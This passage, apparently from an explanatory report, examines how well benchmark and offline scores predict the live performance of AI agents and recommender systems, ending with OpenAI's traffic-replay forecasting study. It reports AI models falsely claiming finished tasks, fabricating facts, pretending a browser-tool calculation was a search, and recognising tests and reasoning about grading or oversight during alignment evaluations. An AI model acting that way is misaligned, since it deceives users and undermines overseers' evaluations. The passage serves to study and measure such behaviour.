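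Lu and colleagues describe the low scores on harder tasks as a gap between research and production, but measuring that gap would require results for the same agents in live use.

### Problems seen in training

Another weakness of public benchmarks is that their questions and answers often end up in the text that developers use to train new models. A model can then recall an answer that it couldn't have worked out. Roig cites an experiment in which Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on programming problems from the website Codeforces. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems added before 5 September 2021 but none of the easy ones added later.

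That model is now old, but outsiders often can't tell how much the same problem affects newer ones. A 2024 survey that Roig cites found only 9 of 30 prominent models came with information on overlap between training and test data. Random names and numbers, as in KAMI, prevent a model from recalling an exact answer, but a developer can still train it heavily on the same type of question, which could improve its score more than it improves its ability at other work.

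The retailer's private refund records are unlikely to be in any model's training data. But its team can create a similar problem by rewriting the agent's instructions until the agent passes the same 300 cases, because the score would then rise partly from fitting the instructions to those cases. Lorica therefore recommends keeping some cases out of development.

### Faulty test cases

τ-bench is not the only benchmark with faulty test cases. A faulty test can reject a correct answer, which makes a model look worse than it is, or accept a wrong one, which makes it look better. Krentsel and colleagues cite audits of leading benchmarks that found wrongly accepted solutions, which they attribute to vague task descriptions and flawed grading software.

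*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025) cites the extreme case of an agent that passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks by doing nothing. τ-bench grades only the final state of the database. When the right response is to refuse a request, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that never acts will pass. A score of 38% on those tasks could therefore come from an agent that handles two-fifths of requests well or from one that handles none.

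Faulty tests can also change which model looks best. The same analysis, as Mehta summarises it, found that adding tests to SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults from GitHub, changed 41% of its rankings. If weak tests accept some wrong solutions, they raise the score of a model that produces many plausible but wrong solutions more than the score of one whose solutions are usually either right or obviously broken.

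### The software around the model

Benchmark tables usually list language models, but a company uses a model inside other software. That software determines which documents the model sees, which tools it can call and what happens after an error. Lu and colleagues tested several models in more than one agent product, with these average scores:

| Model | Claude Code | Codex | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
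| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.4 | 53.5 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.8 | not tested | 49.9 |
| GLM-5 | 48.7 | 49.9 | not tested |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.9 | 43.1 | not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.5 | 47.6 | 54.9 |

Claude Opus 4.6's score varied by 11 points depending on the product it ran in, and GPT-5.2's varied by 15. GPT-5.2 scored well below Gemini 3 Pro in Claude Code but above it in GitHub Copilot. The retailer would therefore learn little from a published GPT-5.2 score unless its refund agent used similar software.

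Smaller differences may be due to chance. Lu and colleagues ran their best combination three times, and the scores had a standard deviation of 1.83 points. They reported that figure as the 95% confidence interval, but the usual formula gives about ±4.5. Claude Code's three-point lead over GitHub Copilot with the same model is well within that range.

### Costs and policy breaches behind a single score

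A benchmark that reports only the share of tasks completed leaves out the cost of running the agent. Mehta tested six agents on 300 invented business tasks. The most successful agent completed 74.1% at $5.12 per task, while another completed 68.7% at $0.31. Over 10,000 tasks, the more expensive agent would complete 540 more and cost $48,100 more. That is about $89 for each extra success, which is probably more than it would cost to have a clerk do many of those tasks.

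The score can also hide policy breaches. On Mehta's customer support tasks, a GPT-4 agent and a specially trained agent had similar completion rates, at 78.3% and 81.7%. But the GPT-4 agent broke a rule in 13% of the actions to which a rule applied, compared with 5% for the trained agent. If the retailer looked only at completed tasks, it would miss this more important difference.

Mehta combined cost, speed, task success, policy compliance and consistency into one score. He reports that this score predicts "production success" with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.41 for task success alone. But "production success" here means how ready 15 specialists thought the agents were for deployment. The result is evidence that experts care about more than task success, but it doesn't show that the combined score predicts failures in use.

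Benchmark scores can also hide how much human checking an agent needs. *READY or Not* (2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audit cases. For each system, it looked for the cheapest division of work between agent and people that met a reliability target, then checked the result on held-out cases. Two systems scored only 0.3 percentage points apart when working alone but needed different amounts of human oversight to be reliable.

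Two agents with the same benchmark score can make different numbers of unchecked mistakes if one agent's confidence scores are better at predicting its errors. Suppose two refund agents each get 27 of 100 requests wrong, and each sends the 40 with the lowest confidence scores to staff. If the first agent's 40 include 25 of its mistakes, only two remain among the 60 requests it handles alone. If the second agent's confidence scores predict errors no better than chance, its 40 include about 11 mistakes, and about 16 go unchecked.

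### The source of the 37% gap

Commentators on business AI often say that agents perform 37% worse in production than in the laboratory. Mehta attributes this figure to Amazon Web Services research by Liu and others, but the title and reference number in the citation belong to *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration* by Shu, Das and colleagues (2024), where the 37% measures something else.

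Shu and colleagues compared a team of AI agents with a single agent that had all the team's tools. In 30 software development scenarios, the team met every goal in 90% and the single agent in 53%, a difference of 11 scenarios. Both results came from laboratory tests, in which language models played the users and simulated the results of the tools, and another language model graded the conversations.

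Mehta's summary of the report gives 90% for coordinated agents and 53–60% for single agents in the same sentence as the supposed 37% gap, so the gap is most likely a misreading. The figure isn't evidence of how far performance falls after release, and a company can't forecast live results by subtracting it from a benchmark score.

### What a benchmark ranking can still do

Benchmarks can still help a company shorten its list of candidates. Among the models that KAMI also tested, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combined ten benchmarks in 2025, correctly ranked the best model first and the worst last. The worst, Llama 3.1 8B, failed even KAMI's checks on following simple instructions. But the index ranked Claude 3.5 Haiku second from last, although it was near the top on KAMI. A company that dropped the two lowest-ranked models would have lost a good one. It is safer to drop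 a model because it fails tasks that are plainly easier than the company's own.

A ranking can survive even when the scores themselves don't. Suppose a company's work consists of several kinds of task. A model's expected success rate is then:

live success rate = sum over kinds of task of (share of the work × success rate on that kind)

A benchmark score is an average of a model's success rates on different kinds of task, weighted by each kind's share of the benchmark. Those shares differ from the shares in a company's work, so a model may score much higher or lower at the company. Model A will still outscore model B if it is better at every kind of task, but if each model is better at some kinds, their order depends on the mix of work.

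In KAMI, Llama 4 Maverick scored 74.6% overall, and Qwen3 14B, with its reasoning mode off, scored 58.7%. On three questions about tables of data, Llama succeeded in 54% of attempts and Qwen in one of 720. But on one database question, Qwen succeeded every time and Llama in 55% of attempts. If a company's work consisted only of these two kinds of task, Qwen would be the better choice once the database question made up more than about 54% of the work, despite its much lower overall score.

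The candidates must also rank in roughly the same order by success rate at the company as on the benchmark. This is more likely if the company runs the models with software similar to the benchmark's, and if faulty test cases and exposure to the questions in training affected all the candidates about equally. A large lead also makes a change in order less likely. In AlphaEval, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest in all three products in which Lu and colleagues tested several models, although its score varied by 11 points across them. The order of the other models changed with the product.

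The retailer can check whether the benchmark's ranking holds for its own work by running more than three of the ranked models on its refund cases. Three models would match the benchmark's order by chance one time in six, but five would do so only one time in 120.

Testing ten candidate models on 300 cases, with five runs per case, would take 15,000 runs and cost between about $4,000 and $77,000 at the prices per task in Mehta's tests. If benchmark results let the retailer safely discard seven of the models first, it would need only 4,500 runs.

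## How well offline scores have predicted live experiments

An A/B test is the best check on an offline score because it assigns users to versions at random. If the retailer replaced version A with version B in December, complaints might rise because Christmas parcels were late. In an A/B test, late parcels affect both groups about equally, so a clear difference in complaints must come from the change in the agent.

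One experiment gives only one pair of numbers, an offline score and a live effect. To judge whether the score predicts the effect, the company needs many pairs. It ranks its versions by offline score, ranks them again by live effect compared with the version in use at the time, and calculates the rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of versions and d is the difference between a version's offline and live ranks. If five versions rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 offline and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 live, Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8. If the live order exactly reversed the offline order, ρ would be −1.

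### GitHub Copilot in 2026

Microsoft's CodeAI and VS Code teams (2026), in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, made this comparison for a tool that suggests changes as a programmer types. They wanted one language model to do the work of three. In Phase 1 they combined the two models that suggest edits near the cursor and further away, and in Phase 2 they added the job of the third, which completes code at the cursor. They used five offline benchmarks:

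- Simulation Tests replay recorded editing sessions and compare the model's suggestions with examples that people have labelled good or bad. A language model marks suggestions that match none of the examples.
- Augmented HumanEval removes a piece of code, asks the model to fill the gap and runs the result through automatic tests.
- Output View Kind counts the kinds of suggestion a model makes and how often it makes none, without judging their quality.
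- Pseudo-Online Evaluation uses past situations in which a programmer accepted a suggestion, rejected one or received none. A language model judges the new suggestion in the light of what happened then. The teams built this benchmark specifically to predict live results.
- Qualitative Must-Haves has 19 cases based on failures from internal testing, and a language model marks each one pass or fail.

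The teams started A/B tests on 24 candidates and stopped four early, mostly because the interim results were clearly bad. That left 20 full experiments, ten in each phase. Most ran for at least a week. The live measures included how many suggestions users accepted or dismissed, and how much accepted code was still in place five minutes later. These are some of the rank correlations:

| Offline measure | Live outcome | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
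|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation Tests, total score | Suggestions accepted | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Simulation Tests, total score | Suggestions dismissed | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Augmented HumanEval, multi-line tasks | Code kept | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Output View Kind, cases with no suggestion | Code kept | 0.28 | −0.19 |
| Pseudo-Online, ratio of acceptances to rejections | Suggestions dismissed | −0.71 | −0.45 |
| Pseudo-Online, ratio of acceptances to rejections | Code kept | 0.10 | −0.24 |
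| Pseudo-Online, accepted suggestions no longer made | Code kept | 0.41 | −0.10 |
| Qualitative Must-Haves, cases passed | Code kept | one score only | 0.06 |

The strongest correlation is between scores on the Simulation Tests and the number of suggestions dismissed. Candidates with higher scores had hardly more suggestions accepted. They also showed more suggestions overall, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.65, so the benchmark may partly measure how often a model makes suggestions.

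Three of the correlations with code kept changed sign between the phases. Candidates that held back more often tended to leave more code in place in Phase 1 but less in Phase 2, so a selection rule based on the Phase 1 pattern would have favored the wrong candidates in Phase 2. The Pseudo-Online ratio predicted dismissals more consistently, but its 95% intervals were wide, running from −0.95 to −0.09 in Phase 1 and from −0.92 to +0.34 in Phase 2.

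The teams selected 18 pairings of an offline and a live measure, which gave 32 correlations after leaving out four without enough Phase 1 data. If none of the 32 were real, one or two would still be expected to pass the usual 5% test by chance. The teams therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which requires the k-th smallest of m p-values to be below 0.05 × k ÷ m for at least one k. For a single strong result to pass among 32 tests, its p-value would have to be below about 0.0016. Even a correlation of 0.84 across ten experiments falls short, with a p-value of about 0.004. None of the correlations the teams displayed passed.

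The teams concluded that their results support "outcome-specific hypotheses rather than a validated offline ranking of online performance". That conclusion is fair, but the results don't show that the benchmarks are useless. With ten experiments, a single correlation has to reach about 0.65 to pass even the uncorrected test, and a true correlation of 0.5 would reach that threshold only about three times in ten.

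A benchmark that scores only the model may also fail to predict what users do because it doesn't account for how the editor uses the model. When the Microsoft teams changed only the model, switching to the last Phase 2 candidate, dismissed suggestions rose by 12.24%. When they released the same model with four changes to how the editor requested and displayed suggestions, dismissals fell by 10.06%, although that fall was only just significant before correction for multiple tests.

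### Earlier results from ranking systems

Most of the older evidence comes from systems that choose which hotels, pictures or advertisements to show. Engineers at Booking.com reported early on that offline gains often produced no gains in live use. *Learning to Match* (Mavridis, Estevez and Bernardi, 2018) describes new models that beat a successful older model offline but had no effect on the business, and gives three main explanations.

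The selective labels problem arises when a company can observe the outcome a model predicts for only some cases. For example, a model might predict whether a shopper will make a special request, but only shoppers who book can make one, so the company can measure the model's accuracy only on those who book.

An offline gain can also be hard to detect in a live experiment because a better model mostly agrees with the one it replaces. An A/B test can detect a difference only among users whom the two models would treat differently. If one model makes yes-or-no predictions with 80% accuracy and the other with 90%, they disagree on at most 30% of cases, and only if they never make the same mistake. At 95% and 97%, the maximum is 8%. As models improve, further gains affect fewer people and become harder to measure.

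The last explanation is that a model's accuracy may matter little to the feature that uses it. Booking.com used models for decisions ranging from the colour of a page element to which accommodation to show. Often a fairly good model already delivered most of the feature's value, and only a large improvement in accuracy made a visible difference.

*150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (2019), by the same three authors, found a correlation of about −0.1, indistinguishable from zero, between the gain in offline performance and the gain in the business measure.

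Pinterest, where users collect pictures on boards, had mixed results. In *Related Pins at Pinterest*, Liu, Rogers and colleagues (2017) compared the offline and live results of several past changes to their ranking model. The offline scores predicted very well how often users would enlarge a picture or click through to its website, but they poorly predicted saves, which the team most wanted to increase. The team kept using offline scores as a rough check and used A/B tests to decide on changes.

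Live experiments had a weakness at Pinterest too. One component promoted previously popular results for everyone. If a new model found better pictures, the component could start showing them to the comparison group as well, understating the new model's benefit.

Etsy, an online marketplace, reported more success. Aryafar, Guillory and Hong (2017), in *An Ensemble-Based Approach to Click-Through Rate Prediction for Promoted Listings at Etsy*, predicted which advertised products shoppers would click. Their main offline measure was AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen clicked product above a randomly chosen unclicked one. They found that AUC gains of more than 1% consistently led to significantly more clicks in several rounds of A/B tests. They gave no correlation or count of experiments, so it is hard to know how strong the relationship was.

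Peska and Vojtas scored 800 variants of a recommendation system offline and tested 12 of them on a Czech travel agency's website for a month (*Off-line vs. On-line Evaluation of Recommender Systems in Small E-commerce*, 2018). Variants with better offline ranking accuracy tended to attract more clicks from visitors who had looked at only a few tours, but fewer from those who had looked at 16 or more. Peska and Vojtas suggest that the more experienced visitors had already seen the obvious choices.

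For visitors with one to five earlier views, Peska and Vojtas's figures give a rank correlation of about 0.44 between AUC and clicks. Two variants with the same AUC of 0.80 had the best and worst click rates, at 1.12% and 0.56%. The worst one did not treat a tour as similar to itself, so most of its recommendations left out tours the visitor had already viewed. Peska and Vojtas suspect that people wanted to see some of those again. They used the 12 results from the first live test to predict which of the 800 variants would do best, then ran a second live test. The predicted winners got slightly more clicks than the best variant from the first test, but the difference could have been chance.

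The strongest correlations come from advertising on Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval*, studied the early stages of a system that narrows a large pool of advertisements to a few. Standard offline measures count how many of the right advertisements a model picks but ignore how much each is worth. Wang and colleagues instead measured the share of the available revenue that a model's top choices would capture:

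score = expected revenue of the model's top m ÷ expected revenue of the top m in the reference order

Suppose four advertisements have expected revenues of 10, 8, 5 and 1, and the model should pick the best two. If it picks those worth 10 and 5, it scores 15 ÷ 18, or 83%; if it picks those worth 10 and 1, it scores 61%. Counting only correct picks would give both choices 50%.

They tested several models live and calculated R², the share of the variation in live revenue that a straight-line fit to each offline measure explains:

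| Offline measure | Later stage | Earlier stage |
|---|---|---|
| Share of available revenue | 0.902 | 0.725 |
| NDCG, which gives more weight to the top of the list | 0.793 | 0.315 |
| Recall, the share of right advertisements found | 0.509 | 0.504 |
| OPA, the share of pairs in the right order | 0.140 | 0.259 |

An R² of 0.902 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95. The figure is slightly inflated because the researchers tried values of m from one to six and reported the best result, but even the worst value gave an R² of 0.830 at the later stage.

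Wang and colleagues also ran a test closer to a real forecast. They predicted revenue gains of 0.33% and 0.62% for two larger models, then ran each on 10% of traffic for seven days and measured gains of 0.38% and 0.69%. Both measured gains were within 20% of the forecasts, though two forecasts are a small sample.

### What separates the successes from the failures

The offline measures that worked best measured nearly the same thing as the live outcome. Etsy predicted and then measured clicks, while Kuaishou weighted its choices by expected revenue and then measured revenue. At Kuaishou, changing only the offline measure raised R² from 0.140 to 0.902 for the same models and experiments. Copilot's benchmarks mostly measured whether a suggestion was good, but the live outcomes also depended on how many suggestions users saw and when.

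Offline scores also predict live results better when the part under test largely determines what users experience. At Kuaishou, the correlation was weaker at the earlier stage, where more components contributed to the choice and could compensate for one another. Booking.com's loosely connected models and Copilot's editor settings are more extreme examples.

Ranking systems have another advantage over systems that write text, because the stored data contain users' real reactions to the items a new model will rank. If a shopper clicked on a necklace last week, Etsy can check whether the new model would have placed it near the top. But if a new version of the refund agent writes a different reply, the records contain no reaction to that reply, so a grader has to guess how the customer would have reacted. This may partly explain why the Copilot results are weaker, though comparing different companies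 with different measures can't confirm this.

The retailer should therefore decide which live outcome it cares about before choosing an offline measure. If it wants fewer wrong payments, it could score each test case by the money wrongly paid or withheld instead of counting every error equally. It should also test the whole agent, including the messages and buttons customers see, and calculate results separately for groups that may behave differently, such as new and regular customers.

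### Estimating a live result from logged choices

Sometimes a company can estimate how a new version would have performed from records of the old one, without a new live experiment. This is called counterfactual estimation. It requires the old system to have made some choices at random and to have recorded the probability of each. The company then gives more weight to the outcomes of actions that the new version would choose more often:

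estimate = average of (outcome × new probability of the action ÷ old probability of the action)

Suppose the retailer's agent can offer a customer whose parcel is late either a voucher or a refund of the delivery charge. In each of 1,000 cases, version A offered a voucher with probability 80% and a refund with probability 20%.

| Action | Cases | Satisfied customers | Version A | Version B | Weight |
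|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voucher | 800 | 400 | 80% | 30% | 0.375 |
| Refund | 200 | 160 | 20% | 70% | 3.5 |

Version A satisfied 560 customers, or 56%. The estimate for version B is (400 × 0.375 + 160 × 3.5) ÷ 1,000, or 71%. The calculation works because version A chose between refunds and vouchers at random, so the two groups of customers were similar. If staff had offered refunds mainly to patient customers, the 80% satisfaction rate among them would not reliably predict how other customers would respond to a refund.

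Li, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines*, applied this method to one component of a commercial search engine. They reported promising results and argued that a single log could be used in place of many A/B tests. Peska and Vojtas describe later work by Gilotte and colleagues, who evaluated a new estimator of this kind on data from 39 past A/B tests. Peska and Vojtas also mention a study of Spotify playlists in which some corrected estimates seemed to predict live results well, but it did not compare them with uncorrected estimates, so it is hard to tell how much the correction helped.

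The estimate becomes unreliable when the new version often takes actions that the old one rarely took. If version A had offered refunds only 1% of the time, the log would contain about ten refunds, each with a weight of 70. One more satisfied customer among those ten would raise the estimate by seven percentage points.

If version B does something version A never did, such as sending a replacement, version A's probability of doing it is zero, so the weight is undefined and no calculation can recover how customers would have reacted. This is a serious problem for agents that write free text, because version A would almost never have produced exactly the same reply. The problem gets worse when a task has several steps, because the weights multiply. If version B is 1.5 times as likely as version A to take each of ten steps, the weight for the whole task is about 58.

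A company can collect better data by making some choices at random. Liu and colleagues showed unranked, randomly chosen pictures for a small share of requests, because data from their existing model covered only the pictures it already ranked highly. New models trained on the random data performed better than models trained on the ordinary records. The retailer could safely randomize who receives vouchers and small delivery refunds, but it shouldn't randomize who receives large payments.

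### Candidates that never reach a live test

All these correlations come from versions that somebody chose to test live. Companies usually choose the ones with good offline scores, so the tested versions have similar scores and the remaining differences are mostly noise. Statisticians call this range restriction. If offline scores follow a bell curve and relate to live effects in a straight line, the correlation among the tested versions is:

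r(tested) = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation among all candidates, and u is the spread of scores among the tested candidates divided by the spread among all candidates. If the company tests only the top 10%, u is about 0.41, and a correlation of 0.6 among all candidates falls to about 0.3 among the tested ones. An analyst who saw only the 0.3 would underestimate how well the score had screened out bad candidates.

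The Microsoft teams did 208 runs of reinforcement learning, a form of training, but sent only 24 candidates to A/B tests. From late in Phase 1, candidates had to do well on the 19 Qualitative Must-Haves cases before they could be A/B tested. The nine Phase 2 candidates with a score on that benchmark therefore had scores within a narrow range, and the correlation of 0.06 between those scores and code kept is weak evidence of how the rejected versions would have done.

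The travel agency study avoided much of this problem because Peska and Vojtas deliberately included variants with some of the worst offline scores. Aryafar and colleagues also ran live tests of models that had done worse offline than the existing one. But a sample of the best and worst versions can show a higher correlation than a typical set would. For the retailer, the fairest check would be to test a few candidates drawn at random from all those safe to release.

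Noise in the live results also lowers the correlation. If half of the variation in measured live effects is due to chance, a true correlation of 0.8 will appear as about 0.57 on average. Longer experiments reduce this noise. At Kuaishou, the two seven-day forecasts had smaller errors than the average for the one-day tests, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to the longer run.

### Average benefit and rare failures

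An offline score can correlate perfectly with an average outcome and still miss rare failures. Copilot's Phase 1 candidates sometimes wrote the right line of code but inserted it in the wrong place. Neither the offline benchmarks of the time nor the A/B tests revealed this fault, and the teams found it by using the tool themselves. Most of the Phase 1 candidates they rejected had similar faults, such as duplicated code or misplaced lines.

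The teams created Qualitative Must-Haves in response. This test barely correlates with average live outcomes, but the teams still find it useful for catching known faults before release. A company that dropped every test with a low correlation would lose this check.

A live experiment can miss a rare failure because it is too small. Suppose the retailer wants an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a rise in customer satisfaction from 56% to 58%, it needs about 9,600 requests for each version. An agent handling 50,000 requests a month would receive that many in under two weeks. But if version B doubles the rate of refunds to the wrong person from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the retailer needs about 235,000 requests for each version to detect the change, which would take more than nine months.

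The retailer therefore can't rely on a two-week A/B test to show that version B won't make rare but expensive mistakes. Before release, it can run targeted tests or forecast misbehaviour rates from past traffic. It can also limit the damage with a canary release, which gives the new version only a small share of traffic at first. If one wrong refund could cost more than a month of better service would earn, the retailer should keep human approval for refunds even if version B performs better in the live experiment.

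## Replaying past traffic through a new model

Traffic replay runs a new model on the recorded inputs of an earlier deployment. Unlike an A/B test, it does not expose real users to the new version, and unlike a written test set, it is not limited to situations that somebody thought to include. The retailer could give last month's refund requests to version B and count its mistakes without any customer seeing a reply. In June 2026 OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, a detailed study of how well such replays forecast live behaviour.

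### From recorded conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues replay ChatGPT conversations in five steps:

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete everything after it.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
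4. The team adds any important new kinds to its list, freezes the grader for each kind and counts how often each one occurs. Those rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

In their notation, r(X → Y) is the rate of a fault when model X answers conversations recorded with model Y. GPT-5.4 followed GPT-5.2, so the forecast for GPT-5.4 is r(5.4 → 5.2). This is compared with r(5.4), the rate in live use.

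Each replay covers only one reply. If the new model would have led the user to ask something different, the replay can't show the rest of the conversation. In preliminary experiments, the team simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts. Still, the share of cases with a mistake can be higher than the rate per reply. If the refund agent makes a mistake in 0.5% of its replies, independently each time, about 2.5% of cases with five replies will contain one.

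The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, when the current model was first GPT-5, then GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It took GPT-5 as the starting point and made forecasts for the three later releases. It tracked 20 categories of fault. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others concern misleading conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

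The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the best evidence because the team fixed them before looking at the outcomes. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, but it improved its replay software after the release and registered a revised set on 20 April, the day before it first inspected the live results. The forecasts for the two earlier releases are retrospective.

### Direction of change, compared with difficult prompts

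OpenAI already had a test called Challenging Prompts, which uses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. It covers nine of the content categories, so over three releases there were 27 changes whose direction both methods could predict:

| Size of the live change | Number of changes | Replay correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |
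| Total | 27 | 20 | 16 |

Replay predicted the direction of large changes much better than Challenging Prompts did. For small changes, both methods did little better than chance. Three of the six large changes that Challenging Prompts missed were in extremist content, where its prompts had become too easy. No version had failed any of those prompts, so the test could only predict no change.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* repeats the 12-in-13 result as 92% accuracy without mentioning that it covers only these nine categories. Across all tracked categories, replay correctly predicted 84% of the large changes.

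### Rates, compared with assuming no change

Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each release, predicted and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5. A forecaster who knew only which faults are usually common would also get a high correlation, because some faults are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4, for example, fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies but mentioned being in an evaluation in about 2.

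The naive forecast of no change does almost as well on these measures. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for the naive forecast, and both have a median error of about 1.5.

The team's formal test also found no clear difference. It scored each forecast by how likely the forecast made the actual count. If graders find K faults in N live replies and the forecast rate is p, the score is:

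score = −[K × log(p) + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] ÷ N

Replay had the lower, and therefore better, score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse than the naive forecast's, and the test gave a p-value of 0.66. The average depends heavily on a few common faults. For example, replay predicted 127 fabricated facts per 100,000 replies, when the previous rate was 268 and the actual new rate was 322. Without that category, replay would have had the better average.

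Replay did better against rate estimates derived from Challenging Prompts, with the lower score in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this result as confirmatory because they corrected a mistake in those estimates after seeing the outcomes.

The paper emphasises the categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold. Replay had a smaller error than the naive forecast of no change in 8 of those 11 categories, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Large changes matter most for a release decision, but the naive forecast is by definition wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 where rates changed that much, and nobody knows before release which rates will change.

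A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often the large changes that replay predicts actually happen. For GPT-5.4, eight of the 20 forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's live rate by a factor of 1.5 or more. Four of those eight rates changed by at least that much in the predicted direction, one changed in that direction by slightly less, and three moved the opposite way. On this evidence, a predicted large change is a good reason to investigate before release, but it isn't reliable enough to block a version automatically.

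### Environment error and input error

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The naive forecast of 11.0 was closer, too low by a factor of about three.

To find out why, the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own live conversations as well as on GPT-5.2's. This splits the error into two parts:

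forecast ÷ live rate = [r(5.4 → 5.2) ÷ r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) ÷ r(5.4)]

The first bracket is the input error. Both of its rates use the same model and replay software, so any difference between them comes from the conversations. The second bracket is the environment error, which arises when the same model behaves differently in the replay software than in the live product. The two errors can partly cancel each other.

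Environment error caused most of the largest misses. With a perfect replay environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the software generating the replayed replies differed from the software serving real users, and they have since fixed the difference. This is encouraging because developers can fix their own software more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

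It may also be possible to reduce input error. The team sampled conversations from a long period, but later found that fault rates often varied more during one model's time in service than between successive models. The most recent conversations would therefore probably have been a better guide. The comparison is uncertain because OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those periods.

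The retailer can measure environment error before it releases anything by replaying version A on version A's own records. Suppose version A got 2% of decisions wrong in live use but gets only 1% wrong in replay. The replay is then missing half the mistakes. If it distorts version B's results by the same factor, the retailer can correct for it:

forecast for B = live rate of A × (replay rate of B ÷ replay rate of A)

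If version B gets 1.5% wrong in replay, the corrected forecast is 3%. Based on the published rates for the nine content categories, this correction would have lowered the median error of the GPT-5.4 forecasts from a factor of about 1.5 to about 1.25. But it would have improved four forecasts and worsened four, so the retailer should test the correction on a past release before relying on it.

OpenAI now compares replay with replay for a similar reason. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, gives a median environment error of a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misleading conduct. But OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the replay software so much. A company that improves its replay software should keep the old graders and settings until it has scored the forecasts it made with them.

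### Models that recognise a test

Another reason to replay real conversations is that a model may recognise an artificial test and behave differently. Williams and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-5.2 classify complete records of the model's work as coming from real use or from an evaluation. They also used language models to search GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the text it writes before answering, for signs of reasoning about being tested.

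| Measure | Live use | Replay | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, when asked, calls it an evaluation | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99–100% | 98.9–100% |
| Model reasons that its alignment is under test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Model reasons about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9–76.0% | 0.8–29.1% |

Alignment tests here check whether a model schemes against its developers or cheats to get a better grade. Capability tests measure skills such as programming and mathematics, so they are closer to the tests a business would run.

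The detector mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it wrongly called evaluations came from people trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork. The similar rates for live and replayed conversations are good evidence that replay adds few cues of its own.

The first row doesn't show that GPT-5.2 noticed it was being tested. The detector was given the finished record and a direct question to answer, and GPT-5.2 had neither while it was working. The detector identified nearly all of the capability tests, but GPT-5.2 never wrote during them that its alignment was being tested. GPT-5.2 sometimes thought about how its work would be graded.

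None of the three rates measures whether the model changed its behaviour. To estimate this, the team had another language model read the reasoning and rate, from 0 to 100, how much thoughts about grading had influenced the model's decisions. The ratings averaged 50.5 and 72.7 for the two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.08 in live use. But these ratings are one model's interpretation of another's written reasoning. A direct test would give the model the same task with and without the cues and compare what it did.

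OpenAI researchers write in a post on situational awareness that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that Apollo found low rates of misbehaviour when it tested GPT-6 Astra, but did not consider this substantial evidence about the model's alignment because the model so often recognised that it was being tested.

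All of this evidence concerns deception and rule-breaking, and it doesn't show that an agent reads a refund policy more carefully when it suspects a test. The retailer can still easily remove the most obvious cues, such as customers called "Test User" or orders that all have the same date. Removing them also makes the test more like live use, whether or not the agent would have noticed them.

### Simulated tools for agents

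Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat because the agent's next step depends on what its tools return, and files or databases may have changed since the original task. Giving an unreleased agent access to live systems could also cause real damage during the test.

Williams and colleagues had another language model play the part of the tools. When the candidate agent calls a tool, the simulator writes a plausible response. They used about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's own employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and provided the simulator with four kinds of help:

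- the record of the original task, so that an identical call gets an identical response, including any temporary fault
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator can run commands safely
- a searchable database of calls and responses from other tasks
- read-only access to network services

To check realism, they showed a language model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one in 11.6% of comparisons when the simulator had no help, and in 49.5% when the simulator had all four kinds of help. A perfect simulation would score 50%. The team had tuned the instructions for both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds. The later OpenAI test used GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, as both agent and judge, and the judge picked the simulated version only 42% of the time.

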